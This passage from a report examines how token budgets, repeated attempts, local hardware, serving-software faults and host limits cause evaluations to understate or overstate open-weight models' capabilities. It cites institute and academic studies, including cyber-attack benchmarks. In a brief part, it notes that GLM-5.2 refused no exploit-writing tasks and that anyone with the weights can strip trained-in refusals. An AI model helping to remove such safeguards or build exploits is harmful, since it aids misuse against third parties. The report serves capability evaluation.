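$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a success. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 50%.

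The widely cited *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured how the share of solved tasks grows with the number of attempts. The same arithmetic still applies, though models have changed a great deal since then.

### Recognising a correct answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if a correct answer exists somewhere among the attempts. The operator gains from that only by finding it.

Successful attempts are easy to identify in some tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, which anyone can check immediately. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof without human judgement. For tasks like these, an operator's success rate would be close to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Software tests are less reliable, since faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests.

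Even a small error rate in the checker matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones. Running another 1,000 attempts doubles both numbers, so five in six accepted answers are still wrong.

Open-ended work, such as a research plan or a laboratory protocol, may have no checker. If testing one protocol takes weeks, an operator with 1,000 protocols can test only a handful. Repeated attempts then add little unless the operator or a model can pick out the promising ones.

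If the answers are short, the operator can take the most common one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised the open-weight model's accuracy in maths from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will tend to pick the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more likely.

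*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, five of them open-weight, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and measured the gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer (pass@k) by roughly half. The models consistently solved fewer tasks than that when they had to choose among their own attempts, and in some cases their results got worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the models' attempts than the models themselves were. On tasks like these, pass@k overstates what an unaided operator would get.

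### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which measures the effect of larger budgets on seven benchmarks. All twelve models tested were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results show how much a budget can matter, but they don't measure how much limited budgets understate what any open-weight model can do.

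The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold, which allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call and compacted the record whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and five on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

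Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without, except on the cybersecurity tests, which ran only with feedback. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. With feedback, the model was told whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with graded scores, it was told how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. To prevent endless repetition, another model ended the attempt when three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

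The results take the form of cumulative success curves:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the best score that attempt $i$ reached, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it reached that score. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The curve is then at 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 2 million tokens would report 20%.

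The next table compares the top of each benchmark's typical published budget range with the largest budget in the study. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, so that gains are on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
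| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 86 | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, hard set | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Capture-the-flag | 71 | – | 50M | – | – |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100M | – | – |

The two large gains are averages over six models, and their uncertainties are almost as large as the gains. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so its 11.7-point gain means the models solved an average of 1.4 more tasks each.

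TerminalBench's gain was small, at 1.3 points, but the study extended the budget by only a third because the benchmark's longest time limit already corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. Relative to that increase, scores rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, though the uncertainty is again large. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. An evaluator who uses the shorter time limits, which correspond to about 0.9 million tokens, could miss considerably more than 1.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the gain is small both in points and relative to the increase in budget.

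These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of larger budgets. The study took its low-budget scores from partway through long attempts, and a model told that it had few tokens might have worked faster.

#### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models generally did better at the largest budget. Kendall's τ between release date and score is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and 0 if there is no consistent order. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.87 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, but 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench.

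Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in token budget on capture-the-flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but McFadyen and colleagues found little sign of this on the other three benchmarks they compared. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less to their using fewer tokens. Where the pattern holds, a budget that was adequate for one generation of models understates what the next can do. The usual FrontierMath budget grew from 10,000 tokens in 2024 to a million in late 2025.

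Evaluators often don't report the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for results on these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit. A reader of those sources can't tell whether a model failed at a task or ran out of tokens.

#### Resubmission and separate attempts

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the gain from the first submission to the last useful one, and compares one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts splitting the same budget.

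| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. This version of the exam has no multiple-choice questions, so the models could not work through the options. But someone with an unsolved question has nobody to tell them which guesses are wrong, so the 25-point gain applies only where an operator has some other way to check answers.

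Even the gains without feedback depend on someone recognising the right answer, because models in the study received credit if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

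The 28-point gain on HealthBench from ten attempts is probably overstated. The differences between its grading model's scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. A task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts clears a threshold, so one score that is too high can be enough, even if other attempts are scored too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go equally in both directions, but that applies to an average score, not to this measure. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy, since its grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in the same check.

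Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

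### Open-weight models with large budgets

Research on open-weight models has mostly looked at single contests or small sets of tasks, but some of the gains are very large. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

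For each subtask, the model wrote 5,000 programs. The system ran them on 100 test inputs, generated by other programs the model had written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The model then compared representatives of different groups in pairs, with ten matches per group. The system submitted programs from the groups with the most wins, within the contest's submission limit. These submissions earned 446.75 points and a gold medal, ten points ahead of the best silver medallist. With only 50 programs per subtask, the same method earned 332.27 points.

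How the system chose among the 5,000 programs mattered as much as having so many.

| Way of choosing among the same 5,000 programs | Points |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Random | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Grouping and pairwise matches | 447 |

Choosing at random from 5,000 programs did worse than the full method did with 50. A majority vote barely helped, because most of the programs are wrong on hard problems. The contest's official grader also provided some of the checking, since it scored up to 50 submissions per problem.

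Generating the 195,000 programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and ranking them took as many again. At $1 per million tokens, the two steps together would cost about $14,600. Longer replies also helped gpt-oss-120b, which was still improving at 120,000 tokens per program, even with 5,000 attempts. An endpoint with a lower output cap would therefore have reduced its score however many attempts the evaluator paid for.

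Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, gave DeepSeek's proof-writing model both long and repeated attempts. The model often could not complete a rigorous proof of a hard competition problem within 128,000 tokens, but it could identify flawed proofs, so they gave it its previous proof and its own criticism of that proof and let it try again. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality improved substantially as the number of rounds rose from one to eight.

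For the hardest contests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. In every round it took the 64 best proofs and rewrote each one eight times, each time in response to a different criticism of that proof. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. This allows more than 8,000 rewritten proofs per problem, and about half a million checks if each proof gets 64. Human experts then graded the best proof. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

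These proofs were in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof checker could verify them. The model checked them itself, which worked because DeepSeek had trained it to find real flaws in proofs. The agents that Li, Ming and colleagues tested often could not recognise their own correct answers, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to match this without similar training.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on twelve long, automatically scored tasks, from chip programming to exploiting a browser flaw. Each agent worked for 12 hours. With graded scores like these, the best score rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5.

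Wang and colleagues got better results from the same number of agents by putting them into teams of ten that shared a message board. On a task that required a machine-checkable proof of a mathematical theorem, a single agent averaged 3.5 out of 100, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Across all twelve tasks, ten teams scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents. The team results come from only 10 or 11 runs per task. At equal cost, teams of this fairly small open-weight model beat GPT-5.6-sol, a closed frontier model, on four of eight tasks. The researchers warn that tests of single agents may understate what such teams can do.

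Larger teams were not always better. One team of 100 lost to ten teams of ten on all four tasks tested, probably because its members copied one another and settled on one solution too early. Putting one agent in charge of the others also lowered scores, but Moonshot has trained a model for that role. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, a mode in which the model creates helper agents and assigns them parts of a job. Training updated the coordinating model and left the helpers fixed. The ability to coordinate is in the downloadable weights, but it needs software that can start the helpers, so an evaluator who sends Kimi K2.5 one request at a time will not see it.

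### Where the budget matters most and least

A budget-limited test understates a model's ability most when the model succeeds on only a small share of attempts, the operator can easily check answers, and scores are still rising at the limit. Capture-the-flag tasks meet all three conditions, and all ten closed models were still improving on them at 50 million tokens. Evaluators can check whether an open-weight model is also still improving by giving it ten times the usual budget on a sample of tasks. If its score rises, the result at the usual budget is only a lower bound.

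More tokens help little if a model lacks the knowledge a task requires or already solves nearly every task. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger open-weight model than Qwen3.8-27B, gained little from teams of agents on tasks that were easy for it, because single agents already scored close to the maximum.

Forcing an agent to keep working can make its answer worse. Li, Ming and colleagues told agents to continue whenever they tried to stop, until they had used a set amount of context. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved up to 112,000 tokens and did no better at 128,000. Other models got worse from the start on some kinds of task, and agents often lost correct answers they had found with less context. Summarising the record did not solve the problem. The UK study's curves could not show such losses, because they count a task as solved if any answer along the way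 was correct. Li, Ming and colleagues ran their models through Amazon Bedrock and Hugging Face's hosted service, so faults at the endpoint may have caused some of the instability.

At some point, starting again works better than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and measured their progress in Elo points, as used in chess ratings. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because the best of ten new attempts beats one old attempt with odds of ten to one. Several systems initially gained more than that within one long session, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less in the pooled results. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, extending the session from 6 to 12 hours raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

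The best way to use tokens also depends on the task. For web agents, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that dividing extra computation equally among steps was inefficient and helped inconsistently. Using more on the steps where the model's proposed actions disagreed worked better. *LiveFMBench* (2026), which tests how well models write formal descriptions of what a program should do, found that repeated attempts, longer reasoning and an agent workflow all helped. With few tokens available, the agent workflow helped Qwen3-32B more than reasoning did.

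High token use doesn't prove that an evaluator has measured the best a model can do. On *4DCodeBench*, one Qwen model averaged 752 steps per task but ranked eleventh of 18. Across all the models, token use barely correlated with score.

Repeated attempts can also make a model look better by luck. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b 21 times on a 50-problem maths competition, using a majority vote for each answer. The average score was 39.3 and the best was 42, which is about what chance alone would produce given how much the runs varied. Changing the prompts or the temperature did not improve on plain voting. An operator who could submit only one set of answers should expect to score about 39, because they could not know in advance which run would score 42.

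## What limits a model run locally

A downloaded model is free of the host's limits, but what it can do still depends on the user's hardware, money and skill. These hardly matter for a small model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, as a model for local use. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 60 GB, which fits in a desktop computer with 96 GB of memory. GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 are 25 to 93 times larger, and few people own a machine that can run any of them at the precision the developer intended.

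### Memory for the weights

A model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each takes $Nb/8$ bytes. For 750 billion parameters, that is 1,500 GB at 16 bits, 750 GB at 8 bits and 375 GB at 4 bits. These figures are almost exactly right for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model of 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*.

Real 4-bit files are bigger than the formula predicts because their makers round only part of the network. The two 4-bit builds of GLM-5.3 in vLLM's *GLM-5.3* and SGLang's *GLM 5.3* are about 465 GB and 450 GB, or nearly five bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and should need 1,400 GB, but its files total 1,561 GB. According to Runpod, a GPU rental company, only K3's "experts" are at 4 bits. The rest stays at 16 bits, and the scales for the rounded weights also take up space.

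Experts are alternative sub-networks inside a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 uses 16 of 896 for each token. This saves much computation but no memory, because the next token may use any of the others.

### Memory for the context

While a model writes, the software stores numbers for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. The cache grows with the context. GLM-5.3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of 78 layers, or about 90 KB per token at 16 bits. An index for finding relevant earlier tokens adds up to 10 KB. The total agrees with a measurement by the cloud company Vultr on GLM-5, an earlier model of very similar design, where 69 GB of cache held 691,392 tokens. At 100 KB per token, the cache for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens takes 105 GB.

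In Vultr's set-up, each of the eight chips kept its own copy of the cache next to its share of the weights, which explains why some servers can hold GLM-5.3 but not its full context. An eighth of the 8-bit weights takes up 94 GB, leaving at most 47 GB free on an NVIDIA H200 chip and 86 GB on the newer B200. Storing the full-context cache at 8 bits cuts it from 105 GB to around 60 GB, which fits on the B200 but not on the H200. vLLM therefore recommends eight H200s for ordinary use and eight B200s for the full context. NVIDIA's recipes in *GLM-5.2*, which also cover GLM-5.3, use 16 or 24 H200s and still stop at 250,000 tokens. Z.ai used a 300,000-token context for its published GLM-5.3 score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools.

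Attempts that run at the same time share the cache. Vultr's server could hold the 100,000-token records of about seven agents at once, so an operator who wants fifty attempts has to run most of them later or rent more machines.

Long contexts take less memory in Kimi K3. Lambda, another cloud company, lists 24 layers that use ordinary attention and 69 that use a form needing less memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that these 69 layers keep a store of fixed size, however long the text. But the weights alone nearly fill a server. Runpod's guide for eight B300 chips sets the window to 128,000 tokens to leave room for 16 simultaneous requests, while its hosted endpoint offers the full million. Runpod's shorter window is partly a choice, since Artificial Analysis uses the same eight chips for its K3 reference but divides the cache among them and leaves the window at the model's default.

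Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers, whereas Artificial Analysis used sixteen data-centre chips for the 16-bit version.

| Model | Precision | Size of weights | Hardware in published deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8-bit | about 750 GB | 8 H200 or 8 B200 |
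| GLM-5.3 | 16-bit | about 1,500 GB | 8 B300 |
| Kimi K3 | mostly 4-bit, as trained | 1,561 GB | 8 B300, 16 B200 or 16 H200 |
| Muse Spark Open | 16-bit | about 1,630 GB | 16 GB200 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit | about 493 GB | two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |

### Three operators and what they pay

The best single machine for a hobbyist is probably Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which costs at least $22,299 according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The 4-bit Muse Spark Open doesn't fit on a single Mac Studio when working memory is included, and two cost about $44,600. A 4-bit build of GLM-5.3 should just fit, with around 50 GB left for the context and the operating system.

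Such a machine is also slow. For each token, it reads the model's active parameters from memory, and GLM-5.3 has 39 billion of them, or about 20 GB at 4 bits. The Mac reads 1.2 TB per second, so it can produce at most about 60 tokens per second for a single reply. At GLM-5.2's average of 43,000 output tokens per task, a thousand tasks run one after another would take at least eight days. The price of the Mac would buy about five billion output tokens from a host at $4.40 per million. Generating one reply at a time, the Mac would need more than two and a half years to produce that many tokens.

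A hobbyist running a model locally can still remove an output cap, correct the chat template, change the sampling settings and let an agent run all night. But they cannot run the model at its original precision, use its full context window or make large numbers of attempts at a task.

A group that rents an eight-GPU server for a week can also remove most of those limits. The next table shows weekly prices, calculated by multiplying hourly prices by 168 hours. The list prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and predate an update due in October 2026. The market prices are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

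| Server | What it can run | AWS, one week | Market price, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, without the full window | $8,024–$9,227 | – |
| 8 B200 | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, with the full window | $16,605 | $12,795 |
| 8 B300 | Kimi K3, or GLM-5.3 at 16 bits | $18,870 | $14,582 |

Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or $12,083 a week. It estimates that a customer can get K3 running in about an hour.

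Renting a server rarely saves money unless it is busy. Eight B200s cost $12,795 for a week, which would buy 2.9 billion output tokens from a host at $4.40 per million. The server would have to generate 4,800 tokens per second all week to match that. The threshold is lower for agents, because hosts also charge for the long records that agents resend. The group mainly gains control over the precision, cache settings and inference engine, and no host can limit its requests. It can also fine-tune the model, although that changes the weights.

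A well-funded organisation can rent 72 linked GB200 chips from AWS for $762 an hour, or $128,000 a week. Those chips can run nine copies of GLM-5.3, using eight for each copy. Runpod says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 in production.

Spending more money also speeds up a single long attempt. In vLLM's tests on sixteen GB300 chips, K3 generated 118 tokens per second for one user, so a million tokens would take 2.4 hours. Adding a small draft model, which proposes several tokens at a time for K3 to check, raised the speed to 370 tokens per second and would cut the time to 45 minutes. On sixteen older H200s, one user reported 16.8 tokens per second, which would stretch the same job to more than 16 hours. Few of the limits discussed so far remain for this third operator, apart from those in the model itself, such as its maximum context and the tool formats it learned in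 training.

### Defaults, builds and faults that make a local copy worse

Software defaults, as well as hardware, can limit a local copy. In mid-2025, Ollama's default context window was 4,096 tokens, regardless of the model's own limit, and it dropped the excess from longer prompts without returning an error. Given a 100,000-token set of documents, the model would have received about 4% of the text. Larger windows need more memory, so a small default keeps the program from failing on ordinary laptops.

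The scaffold can also limit a local model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works with a local GLM-5.3 server but caps the context well below a million tokens unless the user adds "[1m]" to the model's name, according to SGLang. The server accepts either name, so a user who leaves out the suffix gets no warning.

A wrong setting can easily break tool calls. SGLang needs the "glm45" parser to separate GLM-5.3's reasoning from its answer and the "glm47" parser to read its tool calls. If someone enters "glm45" for both, which is a reasonable guess, the model can still chat, but its tool calls come back as plain text, so an agent built on it can't take any actions. Kimi K3 is harder to support because its prompt format is a Python program instead of the usual text template. vLLM's developers had to write their own version of that program.

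Many people use heavily quantized builds because nothing else fits on their machines. The standard command on Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* page downloads a 4-bit version. Even a nominally 1-bit build of K3 takes 594 GB, too much for the largest Mac Studio. In tests by Lian and colleagues, 3-bit rounding badly hurt a small model's reasoning and did less harm to a larger model's. Much larger models may tolerate rounding better still, but 1-bit rounding is far more severe. Even easel's 8-bit Qwen copy on an Apple workstation did worse than the hosted one, though rounding may not have been the cause.

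Serving software is least reliable just after a release, for local operators as well as hosts. Within days of Kimi K3's release, a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model that they had tried to run it on sixteen H200s. Each chip should have held about 98 GB of weights, but vLLM's special K3 version loaded 130 GB onto each. Doubling the number of chips reduced this only to 127 GB, so the software was probably copying a large part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it among them. vLLM estimated that the remaining memory would allow a context of at most 22,016 tokens, about 2% of what K3 supports.

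The user then switched to SGLang, which loaded 103 GB per chip and had room for 308,608 tokens of context. With the same weights and machines, the usable context was fourteen times larger. Someone who knew only vLLM might have concluded that K3 needed more hardware. Professional evaluators also run into faults in serving software. Artificial Analysis had to apply a separate fix to SGLang's tool-call parser for its Muse Spark Open reference.

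### When a hosted score is too high

A good host has usually dealt with these problems already, so its endpoint may match or beat a careful local deployment. On the Endpoint Accuracy Index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro endpoint and Amazon's gpt-oss-120b endpoint both scored slightly above the reference. Chance could explain differences this small, but the scores do show that a developer's endpoint is not always the restricted version, and that someone with average skills who downloads the model may well get worse results.

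Hosted tools can raise a model's score considerably. SemiAnalysis lists Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam as 54.7% with tools and 40.5% for a run labelled text-only. If the text-only run used no tools, as its label suggests, tools added about 14 points. The downloaded weights don't come with a search engine or a place to run code. Running code locally is straightforward, but web search usually means paying another company for access. A test of a hosted product with both tools therefore overstates what the weights can do alone, but not necessarily what they can do if the operator adds similar tools.

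The hosted model may have different weights from the released one. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. That ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it was customised to appeal to voters. When LMArena added the released version a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

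The fall of thirty places reflects style more than ability, because voters on such a leaderboard reward pleasant, detailed answers. It doesn't show that the download was thirty places worse at maths or programming. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites Fortune for the broader claim that Meta later admitted using several unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. That claim is second-hand, and the leaderboard case is enough to show the problem. A downloader could not have got the model that people voted for by changing the settings. In the notation used for understatement, the two scores had different $w$, so their difference doesn't measure a host's limits.

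When a developer hosts one version of a model and releases another, tests of the hosted version may not apply to the released one. For example, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before releasing it, so it may respond differently from Meta's hosted Muse Spark models, especially in tests that involve refusals.

### How many people can do better than a good endpoint

One might argue that endpoint scores are good enough, since these costs and pitfalls leave only a few organisations able to get more out of a model than a well-run host does. The prices support this argument for hobbyists, because a $22,299 Mac runs a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 slowly and with less context than the best hosts offer.

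Operators who don't own the hardware to run a model can rent it. AWS rents out eight-GPU servers for as little as one day, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. At AWS's list prices, a day costs from about $1,150 for eight H200s to $2,700 for eight B300s, which a small company, a university group or a criminal gang could afford. Skill is a bigger obstacle than money, but ready-made software images are reducing the skill required. Only operators who want to run many long attempts at once need $128,000 a week.

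Third-party hosts widen access further. Muse Spark Open was available through seven API platforms on the day of its release, so users didn't need their own hardware. But if anyone can rent a good endpoint, a test on that endpoint already shows most of what ordinary users can get. The best hosts of GLM-5.2 matched the reference on the tests in the Endpoint Accuracy Index, so a local operator would have gained nothing on those tests by paying for a server. Local deployment helps only with work the endpoint can't handle, such as very long replies, unusual settings or more simultaneous attempts than the host allows.

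The argument fails completely when the evaluator has used a restrictive endpoint. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the model with a 32,000-token context window at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Most hosts charged the same price for GLM-5.2 with far longer windows. An agent tested on the Featherless endpoint would have to compress or discard its record of earlier steps after a few dozen steps. A user could do better with just an account at another host, without a server or much skill.

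Access may not keep getting cheaper, at least in the short term. AWS raised the hourly price of one type of eight-H200 server from $34.61 to $39.80, according to ITPro, and later listed it at $47.76 in most regions. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499 in 2025 and now costs more than twice that. But over the same period, developers have released models trained for 4-bit weights, which need about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights. This is why Kimi K3 fits on one rented server. At 16 bits, it would need about 5,600 GB, more than two such servers could hold.

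## How public institutes and academic papers test open-weight models

An institute that runs the weights on its own servers avoids hosts' limits, but it still has to choose a scaffold, a token budget and a number of attempts, and any of these can lower a score. Two public institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have published detailed tests of open-weight models in 2026. NIST's website lists CAISI under a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). McFadyen and colleagues did their study of token budgets at AISI.

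### How CAISI runs the weights

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. For both models, CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, so no host could cut replies short or ignore the reasoning-effort setting. It used the developer's recommended context length, output cap, temperature, top-p and system prompt, set reasoning to the maximum, and kept the model's earlier reasoning between turns. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or a third-party endpoint might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

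CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check for faults, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME problems. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. Matching scores make a badly wrong chat template or a very low output cap unlikely. But both tests consist of short questions, so they would not expose a broken tool-call parser or a fault that appears only late in a long agent session.

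In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt gives no help with the mathematics, so it probably raises scores by making answers easier to extract or by matching a format the model saw in training. The third column below subtracts five points from GLM-5.2's scores, the low end of that range.

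| Mathematics test | GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's prompt | GLM-5.2 less five points | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 92.8% | 95.7% |

GLM-5.2 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of three tests with Z.ai's prompt, but would lose all three without it. DeepSeek's scores match those in the May report, apart from rounding, so CAISI probably reused them and didn't test DeepSeek with the prompt.

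For most agent tasks, CAISI used one simple scaffold, the ReAct agent from the testing software Inspect. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.6%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. An operator with a better scaffold or a larger token budget could therefore probably get higher scores from the same weights.

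Refusals are a smaller problem in these tests. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the closed models it used for comparison but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It refused biology questions more often than other Chinese models did. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

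### Weighted tokens

CAISI limits agents by weighted tokens. If $O$ is the number of output tokens, $U$ the number of unique input tokens and $I$ the total input including everything the scaffold resends, the count is

$$B = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads a million unique tokens and receives 20 million in total. Its weighted count is 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000. That is within CAISI's limit of one million for CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of capture-the-flag tasks) and PortBench (rewriting programs in another language), but over its limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

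The weights roughly follow the prices hosts charge. In CAISI's price list, fresh input for GPT-5.4 mini costs 17% as much as output, and input the server has already processed costs 1.7% as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, the figures are 50% and 0.4%.

The UK institute states its limits as total tokens, with 2.5 million per attempt for short cyber tasks and 100 million for simulated network attacks. These totals appear to count resent input in full. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1.2 cents per million tokens. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, so almost all the tokens in such a run must be cheap, resent input.

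This comparison of the limits assumes an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record every turn and writes half of them itself. The scaffold resends the whole record each turn and never compresses it.

| Limit | Turns before the agent reaches it | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, short tasks | 69 | 2.5M | 0.1M |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | 189 | 18M | 0.5M |
| CAISI, PortBench and capture-the-flag | 281 | 40M | 1M |
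| UK, network attacks | 446 | 100M | 2.3M |

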